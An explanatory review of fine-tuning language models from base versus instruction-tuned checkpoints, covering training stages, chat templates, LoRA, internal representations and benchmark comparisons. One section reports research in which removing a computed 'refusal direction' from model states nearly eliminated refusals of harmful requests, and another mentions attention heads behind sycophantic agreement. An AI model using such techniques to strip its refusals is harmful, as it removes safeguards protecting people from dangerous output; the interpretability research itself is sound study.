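# Fine-tuning a specialized model from a base or an instruction-tuned checkpoint

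## What is the difference between a base checkpoint and an instruction-tuned one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Many developers publish their model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so anyone can download the model and train it further. This further training, called fine-tuning, can turn a general model into one that codes medical records or sorts customer complaints.

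Developers often publish a model as both a base checkpoint and an instruction-tuned one. The base checkpoint holds the weights after pretraining, when the network has learned to predict text and little else. The instruction-tuned checkpoint, also called the instruct or chat model, holds the weights after post-training, in which the developer trains the model to follow requests, refuse some of them and answer in a set format. The two checkpoints have the same architecture and much the same knowledge, but they may respond quite differently to the same text.

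### From raw text to assistant

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for the Allen Institute for AI's models of the same name. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including web pages, code and scientific PDFs. At each position in the text, the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. It does this by minimizing the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens with much more mathematics, code and question answering. The model then trains on a final 50 billion tokens (100 billion for the larger model) to learn to handle long documents. The weights at the end of this stage are the base checkpoint.

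Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on pairs of prompts and desired answers. The loss is calculated as in pretraining, except that typically only the answer tokens count. The datasets can be tiny compared with those used in pretraining. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes cutting a pool of more than ten million pairs to fewer than 100,000 for the small Index models of the Chinese video company Bilibili.

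Preference training comes next. Each prompt now has two answers, and the model learns to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains the model directly on these pairs. Some refusals come from this stage. In the more than 100,000 pairs that Li and colleagues built, the preferred answer to an unsafe request was a refusal, and the rejected one was the SFT model's ordinary reply.

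Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For much of Olmo 3's training, the scorer is a program that can check a result or run code. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and its recipe made the approach famous. Contractors wrote sample answers for SFT and then ranked model outputs. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings and graded answers during reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

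OpenAI said this training used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities the model already has. The share has probably grown since. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 9 of 56 days, or 16%, on post-training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, although days are only a rough measure of compute and the nine include repeated runs to tune settings.

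The institute used one base checkpoint to make both Olmo 3 Think, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Both have gone through post-training, so both are instruct checkpoints in the broad sense. A research variant, RL-Zero, is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, without SFT or DPO.

Open-weight developers often publish only the base and final instruct checkpoints, and sometimes only one of them. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no public base checkpoint. Fully open projects also publish the checkpoints in between. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists four successive checkpoints for Olmo 3 7B: base, SFT, DPO and final instruct. It also lists Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute built on the base checkpoint of Meta's Llama 3.1, so different organisations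 can build instruct models from the same base. AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists checkpoints from midtraining and long-context training in addition to the usual set.

*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that makers of open reasoning models typically do not disclose their fine-tuning data. Someone who starts from such a checkpoint is building on training they cannot inspect.

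### One prompt, with and without a chat template

Both checkpoints work the same way, by continuing a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, presents this in its *Chat templates* documentation as the key to understanding chat models.

When OpenAI gave GPT-3 only the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences.", it continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable text prediction, because the prompt could easily have come from a list of exercises. InstructGPT, given the same prompt, began its response with "People went to the moon".

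Today, software usually wraps a request in a chat template before passing it to an instruct checkpoint. The template is fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. For Zephyr-7B, the wrapped input would be a marker that opens the user's turn, the moon-landing request, an end-of-text token, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it would be the request between an opening and a closing instruction tag. Hugging Face uses these two models as its example because both descend from the same Mistral-7B base, yet each performs drastically worse with the other's markup. Without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message about the moon instead of answering it.

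A base checkpoint can also answer a request if the prompt makes an answer the most likely continuation. To get replies from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, put "User:" before the request and "Assistant:" on the line below. This makes the prompt an unfinished transcript, which the model completes.

The special tokens of a real template are riskier. When Ettinger and colleagues included them in midtraining data, the resulting base model emitted them in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. When the same template was written in ordinary text, the score fell only about three points, to 46.02. The team settled on plain line breaks and left the special tokens for SFT. A base model trained this way therefore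 has to learn the special tokens during fine-tuning if the data uses a chat template.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and continued pretraining

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. It needs memory to match, and each specialized model is a complete new copy.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights frozen. Take one weight matrix W with m rows and n columns. LoRA trains two thin matrices beside it, A of size m × r and B of size r × n, where the rank r is far smaller than m or n, and the adapted model computes with

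W + AB

in place of W. (*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) sets it out in this form; in practice a fixed factor also scales the product.) With m and n both 4,096 and r at 16, W has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B have 131,072 between them, less than 1%. For GPT-3, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), 37.7 million trainable parameters were enough to do about as well as full fine-tuning on two benchmarks.

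*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that one of the two thin matrices starts at zero by default. Their product AB is then also zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the chosen checkpoint until training changes it.

How much a low rank reduces LoRA's performance depends on the task. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews the comparisons with full fine-tuning, including one by Biderman and colleagues on Llama-2-7B in which LoRA trailed at ranks 16 and 64. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning, but not for continued pretraining. Biderman and colleagues summarized their results as LoRA learning less and forgetting less. The reduced forgetting matters more when starting from an instruct checkpoint, because there is more behaviour to lose.

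Continued pretraining trains a model further on the pretraining objective, using raw text from one field, such as case law or clinical notes, without prompts or answers. People use it mainly to add knowledge, and a model that has to respond to requests still needs SFT afterwards. Continued pretraining can update all the weights or use LoRA. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated the knowledge of Google's Gemma 3 1B both ways. LoRA fell slightly short of full training at the smallest ranks and matched or slightly beat it at higher ranks. This result is more favorable to LoRA than the Llama-2 result, though the model is a seventh of the size.

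### What post-training changes inside the model

Du and colleagues compared the internals of the released base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They did no fine-tuning of their own, so their findings describe these checkpoints before any specialization.

They first examined where the models store facts. They took pairs of statements that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France", and had the model classify each as true or false. Then they reran the false statement, replacing the internal state at one layer and one token with the corresponding state from the true statement. If the output shifted towards "true", that state carried the fact. Repeating this for every layer and token produced a map of where the fact was stored. Across seven sets of statements, the maps of the Llama base and instruct checkpoints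 correlated at 0.98 to 0.998, and those of base and SFT about as closely. The figures for Mistral were similar, except on one set where the SFT version had a strong tendency to classify false statements as true and the method failed.

These correlations slightly overstate how well the maps match. Du and colleagues set the weaker half of each map's range to zero before comparing, which hides small disagreements, and individual cells in the Llama maps still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, the maps broadly match.

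The researchers also moved internal states between checkpoints. A state from the base model nearly always worked when they pasted it into the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training seems to keep the old encoding of a fact usable and add new encodings that the base model doesn't use.

The internal representation of truthfulness carries over from the base to the instruct checkpoint even more cleanly. Subtracting a model's average internal state on many false statements from its average on many true ones gives a direction that separates true from false. A classifier built from the base's direction sorted the Llama instruct checkpoint's states about as well as one built from the instruct checkpoint's own direction. The differences ranged from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points across six datasets. Adding or subtracting the base's direction also flipped the instruct checkpoint's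 true-or-false answers as effectively as using its own direction.

Refusal behaves differently. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests, and then either removed it from the Llama instruct checkpoint's states or added it to them:

| Direction used on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
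|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| The instruct checkpoint's own | 1% | 100% |
| The SFT checkpoint's | 36% | 98% |
| The base checkpoint's | 95% | 8% |

The base's direction has almost no effect on the instruct checkpoint, and Google's Gemma-2-9B gave the same result. Poor transfer from base to instruct is a solid finding for these two models but a shaky one for the third, the very small Qwen-1.5-0.5B, which fits less well than Du and colleagues allow. Removing the base's direction cut the Qwen instruct checkpoint's refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% reached by removing the instruct checkpoint's own direction. Du and colleagues did not run the refusal test on Mistral. Each figure rests on 100 prompts, and a reply counted as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry".

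The difference in confidence between the two checkpoints remains unexplained. It probably doesn't come from "entropy neurons," a few neurons in the last layer that regulate how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. Du and colleagues identified ten in each checkpoint, and eight to ten of these were the same before and after post-training.

Later work also fits the pattern of instruction tuning reusing mechanisms from the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that lead Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to go along with a user. Most of these heads were already at work in the base checkpoint, but the ten strongest of those that act early had more than twice the effect in the instruct checkpoint.

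Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, examining what each model represents internally separately from what it answers. One task was to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could distinguish the two, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers somewhat worse on average. Post-training improved answers about the truth of negated statements, correcting several base models that had answered wrongly even though their internal states represented the truth almost perfectly. In a training experiment, adding 2,000 labelled authorship judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data improved authorship answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages.

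This suggests that either checkpoint already has most of the knowledge a specialized task needs. The paired checkpoints also lie close together in weight space, which is why an update learned on one can work on the other. The two checkpoints differ in how they turn knowledge into answers, and fairly little data can change that.

### How "base" is a base checkpoint?

The division between text prediction and instruction following has become less clear. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on base models, describes midtraining as further training on unlabelled text, typically from particular domains. But *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) says midtraining data commonly includes instruction-formatted examples, and recent technical reports support this broader description.

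About 6% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix is instruction data, and another 8% is thinking traces, the worked-out reasoning of other models. Part of the instruction data comes from the Tülu 3 SFT set, the same collection used to turn the Llama 3.1 base into an assistant. Two thirds of the data in the later long-context stage also comes from the midtraining mix. When Ettinger and colleagues left the instruction data and thinking traces out of a trial run, the base model's average score dropped from 50.7 to 48.8, with losses in every category they measured.

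Li and colleagues finished pretraining the same partly trained 1.9-billion-parameter model twice, and the only difference was that one run included 7% instruction data. With that data, the model scored 51.21 instead of 43.75 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 28.89 instead of 12.81 on GSM8K. Its score on HellaSwag, which tests the completion of everyday descriptions, was lower, at 57.80 instead of 63.21. Bilibili released full-scale models trained with and without instruction data, which is unusual. Li and colleagues remark that public reports rarely state whether pretraining included such data.

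The newest models go further in the same direction. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the last pretraining stage of Solar Open 2, from the Korean company Upstage, uses 0.9 trillion tokens and adds reasoning and agent data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes midtraining stages of hundreds of billions of tokens in coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5. Much of that data consists of records of agents at work, and the paper criticizes developers for seldom explaining how they put the data together.

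"Base" therefore means a checkpoint from before the developer's official post-training. Such a model may already have seen instructions, which may be one reason why some base checkpoints refuse some harmful requests. For the same reason, a comparison made on a 2023 base may not carry over to a 2026 one, whose midtraining already includes some of what SFT would teach. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* put every candidate base through an identical SFT run before judging it, because the usual benchmarks run on the base itself did not reliably predict how the models would perform after post-training.

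## Which starting point gives better accuracy on the specialized task?

The better starting point depends on the task. When researchers fine-tune both checkpoints on the same examples, the instruct checkpoint scores much higher on competition programming and mathematical proofs. The two score about the same on narrow tasks such as sorting text into categories, and the base checkpoint scores slightly higher in one study of how-to instructions. Most likely, the starting point matters when post-training gave the model a skill that it could not learn from the fine-tuning data.

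Few studies fine-tune both checkpoints under the same conditions and compare the results. Many more fine-tune only one, or compare the two without fine-tuning either, and their results are easy to overinterpret.

### Programming: a reasoning model against its base

Huang and colleagues ran a matched comparison of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and Qwen3-8B-Base. They sampled 80,000 programming-contest questions, 37,000 of them unique, had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B write a worked answer to each, and used the answers for SFT on both checkpoints. They also prepared a second set of answers to the same questions with their own method, TESSY, in which GPT-OSS and Qwen3-8B take turns writing each answer.

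These are the scores on OJBench, a difficult programming benchmark:

| Training data | Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base | Starting from Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | below 7.3 | 18.75 |
| Answers by GPT-OSS alone | about 7.3 | 8.73 |
| Answers by GPT-OSS and Qwen3-8B together (TESSY) | about 7.8 | 25.43 |

Huang and colleagues write that the base model, after fine-tuning on 80,000 examples, scored 10.99% below the reasoning model with no extra training on OJBench and 17.67% below the best fine-tuned reasoning model. Both figures are percentage points, because subtracting them from the reasoning models' scores of 18.75 and 25.43 gives the same base score, 7.76. The fine-tuned base model therefore solved about two fifths as many problems as the reasoning model with no extra training.

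In the middle row, the reasoning model lost more than half of its score after fine-tuning on ordinary data from a stronger model. The two starting points ended only about 1.4 points apart, so a developer who compared only the two fine-tuned models would miss this loss and conclude that the choice hardly matters. Anyone fine-tuning a reasoning model should therefore include the untouched checkpoint in the comparison.

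Huang and colleagues conclude that, for tasks like code generation, returning to the base checkpoint loses more ability than the reasoning model is likely to lose through forgetting. The comparison in the bottom row probably favors the reasoning model somewhat, since Qwen3-8B helped write the data and there was no version written with the base checkpoint's help. But this doesn't affect the comparison with the reasoning model before fine-tuning, which the tuned base failed to match with either dataset.

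### Why good answers made the reasoning model worse

It seems odd that correct answers from a capable programmer should make a model worse at programming. Huang and colleagues put it down to style. They divide the tokens of a worked answer into capability tokens, such as code and numbers, and style tokens, such as "wait" and "but", which connect the steps. The SFT loss then splits into two parts:

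L = L(capability) + L(style)

Each part is the sum, over its own tokens, of how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those of the training data. Training lowers both parts, but the model becomes a better programmer only when the capability part falls.

A base checkpoint can usually learn the style of the training answers easily and without harm, but a reasoning model already has a firmly established style from long post-training. Qwen3-8B tends to begin with "Okay, let's see", while GPT-OSS begins with "We need to solve a problem". Training Qwen3-8B on GPT-OSS's answers forces it to change its connecting phrases throughout, which can interfere with learning the solutions.

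TESSY is designed to combine the solutions of the teacher, GPT-OSS, with the phrasing of the student, Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B first writes up to 20 tokens. A small classifier finds where the connecting phrase ends, and the software deletes everything after it. GPT-OSS then writes up to 20 tokens, and a second classifier cuts them off where a new connecting phrase begins. The two models alternate until the reasoning is complete, and Qwen3-8B writes the final answer. GPT-OSS produces more than three quarters of the tokens.

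The strongest support for this explanation comes from changing the teacher. When the teacher was a larger Qwen3 model, whose style is presumably close to Qwen3-8B's, TESSY beat teacher-only data by 1.07 points. The advantage was 3.45 points with DeepSeek-R1 and about 17 with GPT-OSS.

Other results suggest that style is only part of the explanation. In one variant, Qwen3-8B wrote all the training text itself after seeing the teacher's reference answer, and its OJBench score still fell to 14.22. In another, it wrote five answers and the teacher picked the best, which left the score almost unchanged at 18.32. So familiar phrasing isn't enough to prevent damage or to produce gains. The two kinds of token are also hard to separate, since Huang and colleagues themselves cite evidence that words like "wait" help a model reason.

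Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger reasoning model, avoided this damage and gained a little from GPT-OSS's answers alone, about 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench-Pro (another programming benchmark) and 1.7 on OJBench. TESSY data raised its scores much more, by 6.37 and 10.13 points.

Surprisingly, the base checkpoint had a style of its own. TESSY data beat teacher-only data on Qwen3-8B-Base by 0.43 points on OJBench but by 7.09 on LiveCodeBench-Pro. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the base model answers a programming problem in a set format, much as an instruct model would. Its earlier training may have included instruction data, as many recent base models are trained on such data.

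### Proofs, narrow tasks and how-to instructions

The instruct checkpoint's advantage was even clearer in a test with far less data. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trained a small model to prove difficult theorems, ran SFT on a few thousand worked proofs from three Qwen3-4B checkpoints: the base, an instruct model that answers directly, and a reasoning model. The best average score on 75 graded proofs was 0.29 out of 7 for the base, 2.11 for the instruct model and 2.85 for the reasoning model.

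Poor settings probably don't explain the base model's low score, because it stayed below 0.3 at all eight learning rates tested. The reasoning model's lead over the instruct model is less certain, since each of their averages has a standard error of 0.35. At the lowest learning rate, which can hardly have changed the weights, the reasoning model already scored 2.03 and the instruct model 0.03. The reasoning model therefore probably had most of its skill before fine-tuning, whereas the instruct model learned a good deal from the same proofs that barely helped the base model.

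Narrow tasks give a very different result. In *LoRA Land* (2024), Zhao, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ten small models on 31 tasks, including recognizing disease names, classifying customer support calls and writing database queries. They used LoRA with a rank of 8 and at most 40,000 training steps, with one example per step. They tested both the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. These models are now old, but the comparison is unusually broad.

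The best case for the base checkpoint comes from *How2Everything* (2026), which used 100,000 how-to procedures from web pages. The model had to write the steps for achieving a goal, given a list of resources such as the ingredients of a stew. The score is the percentage of answers in which an automated judge found no critical failure, such as a missing step that would ruin the result.

The table gives the scores from both studies before and after fine-tuning, with those of Zhao and colleagues converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

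| Study and model | Base, before → after | Instruct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 25.2 → 69.6 | 37.0 → 70.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 27.1 → 73.2 | 46.2 → 72.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemma-2B | 14.5 → 65.7 | 32.6 → 64.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemma-7B | 18.7 → 64.5 | 37.7 → 65.6 |
| *How2Everything*, Qwen3-4B | 32.0 → 33.1 | 29.7 → 28.5 |
| *How2Everything*, Qwen3-8B | 35.5 → 35.2 | 35.3 → 32.5 |
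| *How2Everything*, Olmo 3 7B | 24.9 → 26.1 | 30.2 → 22.1 |

On the narrow tasks, each starting point scored higher in two of the four pairs, always by about one point. The Gemma scores may be too low because the software for those models had bugs at the time, but the other two pairs were also split evenly.

On the how-to task, fine-tuning from the base checkpoint scored higher than fine-tuning from the instruct checkpoint in all three pairs, by 2.7 to 4.6 points. This is the clearest counterexample to any rule that the instruct checkpoint gives a more accurate specialist. It is weak evidence for starting from the base, though, because SFT did little for any of the models. The best Olmo result in the table is from the instruct checkpoint before fine-tuning.

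*How2Everything* suggests that the training objective was wrong for the task. SFT teaches the model to imitate one particular procedure for each goal, but the judge accepts any procedure that works. Length probably also played a large part, since the judge tends to favour longer answers. The Olmo instruct model's answers shrank from about 102 tokens to 74, and the base model's from 97 to 88. If we apply *How2Everything*'s estimate of the judge's length preference for the Olmo instruct model, the shorter answers alone would account for roughly 6.6 of the 8.2 points it lost. This calculation is crude because it applies a pattern found across one model's answers to a change made by training, but it suggests that the instruct model lost less real ability than the table implies.

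*Intern-S1* (2025), the report on a scientific model, compares the base and instruction-tuned Qwen3 checkpoints as starting points. To choose between them, the developers ran SFT on a small model from each checkpoint, both directly and after continued pretraining. The instruction-tuned start led only on the coding benchmark.

They guessed that the instruct checkpoint keeps its advantage when post-training has added new skill, but not when it has only activated abilities the base already has, since new training can activate those just as well from either checkpoint. The other matched results mostly fit this guess. Classifying a support call requires little that a base model lacks, while contest programming and proofs are skills that developers of reasoning models focus on in post-training.

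### Does the advantage shrink with more data?

The matched studies show no trend of the base model catching up with the instruction-tuned one as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, though more data might be expected to make up for any head start from post-training. The base was far behind after a few thousand proofs, level after up to 40,000 examples of a narrow task, far behind after 80,000 programming answers, and slightly ahead after 100,000 how-to procedures. The type of task explains these results much better than the amount of data does.

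None of those four studies isolates the effect of dataset size, which would require fine-tuning both checkpoints on, for example, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples of one task. Zhao and colleagues used datasets ranging from 635 to 560,000 training examples and found no significant correlation between size and the quality of the fine-tuned models. But they pooled both kinds of checkpoint, used different tasks at each size and capped the training length, so their result is little evidence about whether one checkpoint catches up with the other as data increases. Better data can also matter more than extra data. When *QED-Nano* cut a training set from 7,500 examples to 4,300 correct proofs, one for each problem, the final score went up.

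*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) fine-tuned models on questions from the American bar exam. Llama 3 reached its best accuracy, 54%, after 20 examples, while Llama 2 needed 225 to reach 37%. The paper credits Llama 3's better start to instruction tuning, but Llama 3 is also a newer and generally stronger model, so the comparison can't separate the two possible causes.

With a very large dataset, fine-tuning either checkpoint can produce a strong programming model. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base and instruct models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on what was then the largest public collection of worked programming answers. They report results well above DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. This shows that starting from a base model can work for programming, but not that it works as well as starting from an instruct model.

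A shrinking advantage is therefore plausible but unproven. It seems safest to expect on narrow tasks, where the fine-tuning data can cover most of the inputs the model will receive. On hard reasoning tasks, 80,000 examples were far too few to replace Qwen3-8B's post-training.

### Medicine and engineering: studies of one starting point

Matched comparisons seem to be rare outside mathematics and programming. Studies in other fields often start only from post-trained checkpoints, so they can't show whether the base checkpoint would have done better.

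*MeditronFO* (2026) trained several post-trained models on one medical dataset, with answers from GPT-OSS-120B, the same teacher that made results much worse in the programming experiment. On multiple-choice medical exams, both sizes of the Swiss model Apertus and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 improved strongly, but the EuroLLM and Gemma models did not. On HealthBench, which tests open-ended answers to health questions, every model improved. Whether a dataset improves an instruct checkpoint can therefore depend on both the checkpoint and the test.

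Reasoning models give mixed results too. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) reports that SFT lowered the reasoning model QwQ-32B's score on circuit questions from 80.78% to under 75%, but raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's by more than 15 points. The paper attributes the drop to heavy reinforcement learning, which it says leaves the weights less able to adapt. It dismisses base models on general grounds as "impractical and unnecessary".

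But *MedReason* (2025) found consistent gains from fine-tuning reasoning models on medical explanations checked against a knowledge graph, a structured database of medical facts. Those gains would be hard to explain if reinforcement learning made models rigid in general. The contrast fits better with the idea that the match between data and model determines the outcome, as in the TESSY experiments, but the two papers differ in so many ways that this is only suggestive.

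### Reinforcement learning from each checkpoint

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so it has no teacher's style to copy. But it has to produce some good answers before there is anything to reward, which should favour the instruct checkpoint early on.

*Search-R1* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to query a search engine while answering questions, with a reward for each final answer that matched the correct one. The instruct checkpoints started with higher rewards and learned faster, but by the end of training the base checkpoints earned about the same reward. In the first 100 steps, the 7-billion-parameter base model mainly learned to stop writing filler.

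On seven test sets the two starting points didn't finish quite so close. *Search-R1* used two algorithms, PPO and GRPO. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer with the group's average. The scores are the average percentage of exactly correct answers:

| Model and algorithm | From base | From instruct |
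|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 30.3 | 32.5 |
| 3B, GRPO | 31.2 | 33.6 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.0 | 39.6 |

At 7 billion parameters, which starting point gives better accuracy depends on the algorithm. Switching algorithms changed the base result by 8.1 points, much more than switching checkpoints did under either algorithm, and GRPO runs tended to collapse if they went on too long. A single row is therefore not enough to choose a starting point.

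At 3 billion parameters, the better starting point depended on the type of question, a pattern the averages don't show. With both algorithms, the base start won on all three sets of simple factual questions, and the instruct start won on all four sets that require combining several facts. A small base model may have trouble learning to plan a series of searches from a reward that arrives only at the end. The pattern disappears at 7 billion parameters, where under each algorithm, one starting point wins on nearly every set.

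When *Search-R1* trained the same models to reason without a search engine, the two starting points finished half a point apart at both model sizes. *Logic-RL* (2025) found a similar result on logic puzzles, with accuracy rising at nearly the same rate from both checkpoints and the instruct one staying slightly ahead. The base model's answers lengthened faster.

Reinforcement learning sometimes fails when it starts directly from a base model. *PEARL* (2026) trains models to turn a problem described in words into a mathematical optimization program, checking their work with a solver as they go. When training started directly from Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward began to fall after about 60 steps because the model couldn't keep to the output format. Reinforcement learning worked on Qwen3-4B-Instruct without SFT, and adding SFT beforehand made little difference to the final result. A base model probably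 needs SFT first for this kind of task.

Model families also differ in how much preparation their base models need. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) ran its main reinforcement learning experiments from Qwen3-4B-Base, but used the instruct checkpoint for Llama-3.2-3B because the base model did not follow instructions reliably. Advice drawn from Qwen base models, which dominate this research, may not apply to other families.

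One theoretical argument for the base is that post-training narrows the range of answers a model gives, and reinforcement learning can't favour a better answer that the model never tries. *Intern-S1* measured this range as entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. On mathematics prompts, just before reinforcement learning, entropy was 0.19 for a model fine-tuned from the base and 0.15 for one that had gone through continued pretraining and SFT from the instruct checkpoint. In the team's experience, ordinary tuning of the settings can often make up for a gap this small.

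The training method can matter more than the starting checkpoint. In the how-to experiments, SFT lowered the Qwen3-8B instruct model's score from 35.3 to 32.5. Reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint raised it to 48.6, with almost no change in answer length. *How2Everything* didn't run reinforcement learning from the base checkpoints, so we don't know how they would have compared.

### Why untuned scores do not settle the matter

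Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned checkpoints before fine-tuning have produced conflicting results about which is better, so testing both on the task and fine-tuning the better one may not be a reliable way to choose.

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), Munjal, Christophe and colleagues tested 16 models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. On GSM8K, with no worked examples in the prompt, base models beat their instruction-tuned versions by up to 32.67 points. The largest gap was for Llama 3 70B, whose base version scored 90.8. With eight worked examples, the gap shrank to about four points, 95.4 against 91.5. The larger base models still had a small lead.

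Each model had 20 attempts at a problem and passed if any one of them was right, so these scores don't measure the accuracy a user would get. The attempts were also generated differently for base and instruct models. For base models, the software started each attempt with a different likely first token and then always chose the most likely next token, which ensures that the attempts differ. For instruct models, it sampled at random, which can repeat the same mistake 20 times when a model is confident. Munjal and colleagues leave a test with identical sampling for future work, so it is still unknown how much of the gap is due to the models.

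On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, base models led in six of the eight pairs without worked examples. The two largest leads, for SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, are suspect because the two base models' rows are identical in six of seven categories. Unrelated models are unlikely to match that closely by chance, so at least one row is probably a mistake. The other six pairs range from a 12-point lead for the base model to a 5-point lead for the instruct model. Worked examples raised most of the base models' scores here too, including Kimi K2's, which rose from 76.2 to 89.4.

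The choice of grading software can change the measured gap between base and instruct checkpoints. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B led the instruct version by 10.8 points with one grader and by 0.8 with another. The graders differed in how well they recognized correct answers written in unexpected notation.

Other comparisons without fine-tuning favour the instruct checkpoint. On *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a collection of Polish exam questions, the instruct version scored higher in eight of nine pairs, by at most 3.45 points. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests what models know about the statistics of real populations, the instruct version matched or beat the base in every model family. On several of its tasks the base scored zero and the instruct model did not, which may reflect a difference in answering the question as asked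 more than a difference in knowledge.

Fine-tuning can quickly remove this sort of difference. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, instruct models led by 12 to 19 points before training, partly because the base models tended to ramble. After training, the gap was about one point in either direction. In the how-to study, Olmo 3's instruct version went from 5.3 points ahead to 4.1 behind. But on competition programming, Qwen3-8B's advantage over its base was real, and training on 80,000 examples did not erase it. An untuned score reflects both skill and the ability to respond properly to the prompt, and a short trial fine-tune of both checkpoints separates these much better.

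## Which starting point keeps to the required format and instructions?

Either starting point can learn the one output format in its fine-tuning data. The instruct checkpoint has an advantage if the finished model must also follow format instructions that weren't in its training data, but fine-tuning on narrow data can remove most of that advantage.

Suppose a model reads insurance claims and returns a record with the same four fields every time, in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It only has to keep to that format. If someone later adds "write the summary in French, in under 50 words" to the prompt, the model also has to follow new instructions.

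No study seems to have fine-tuned both a base and an instruction-tuned checkpoint on the same domain data and then measured how well each follows new format instructions. The evidence comes from studies of only one starting point and from a few comparisons without fine-tuning.

### The format in the training data

*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) measured strict compliance with a fixed format for insurance claims. With format instructions in the prompt, what the paper calls its base model complied 6.5% of the time. An instruct version of Qwen reached 86.5%, and a DeepSeek-R1 model fine-tuned on the task reached 100%. Task fine-tuning can therefore eliminate format errors on a test set, but because the models differ, we can't tell from these figures how much each kind of training contributes.

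A base checkpoint can also pick up a format from examples in the prompt. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, compared base and instruct models prompted with examples, without fine-tuning either. The instruct models gave better answers but kept to the list format only marginally more often. Base models more often mixed different facets of a topic in one list, while instruct models more often gave too few items.

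Instruct checkpoints can break a required format. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) notes that they may put "Sure, here's the answer..." before an answer that should stand alone. When Munjal and colleagues asked instruct models for JSON, some replies had missing or extra braces, and the team ran a repair program on them. Fine-tuning on clean examples would probably remove both problems.

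The choice of checkpoint matters little for a fixed format as long as the developer uses SFT. Reinforcement learning straight from a base model is riskier, as *PEARL* found when Qwen3-8B-Base couldn't keep to the output format.

### How IFEval scores new instructions

The usual test of the second ability is IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built it from instructions that a program can check. Its 541 prompts each contain one or more of 25 types of instruction, such as a number of paragraphs, a forbidden word or a closing phrase. One prompt asks for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. The program checks the lowercase instruction by looking for capital letters, without measuring the quality of the writing.

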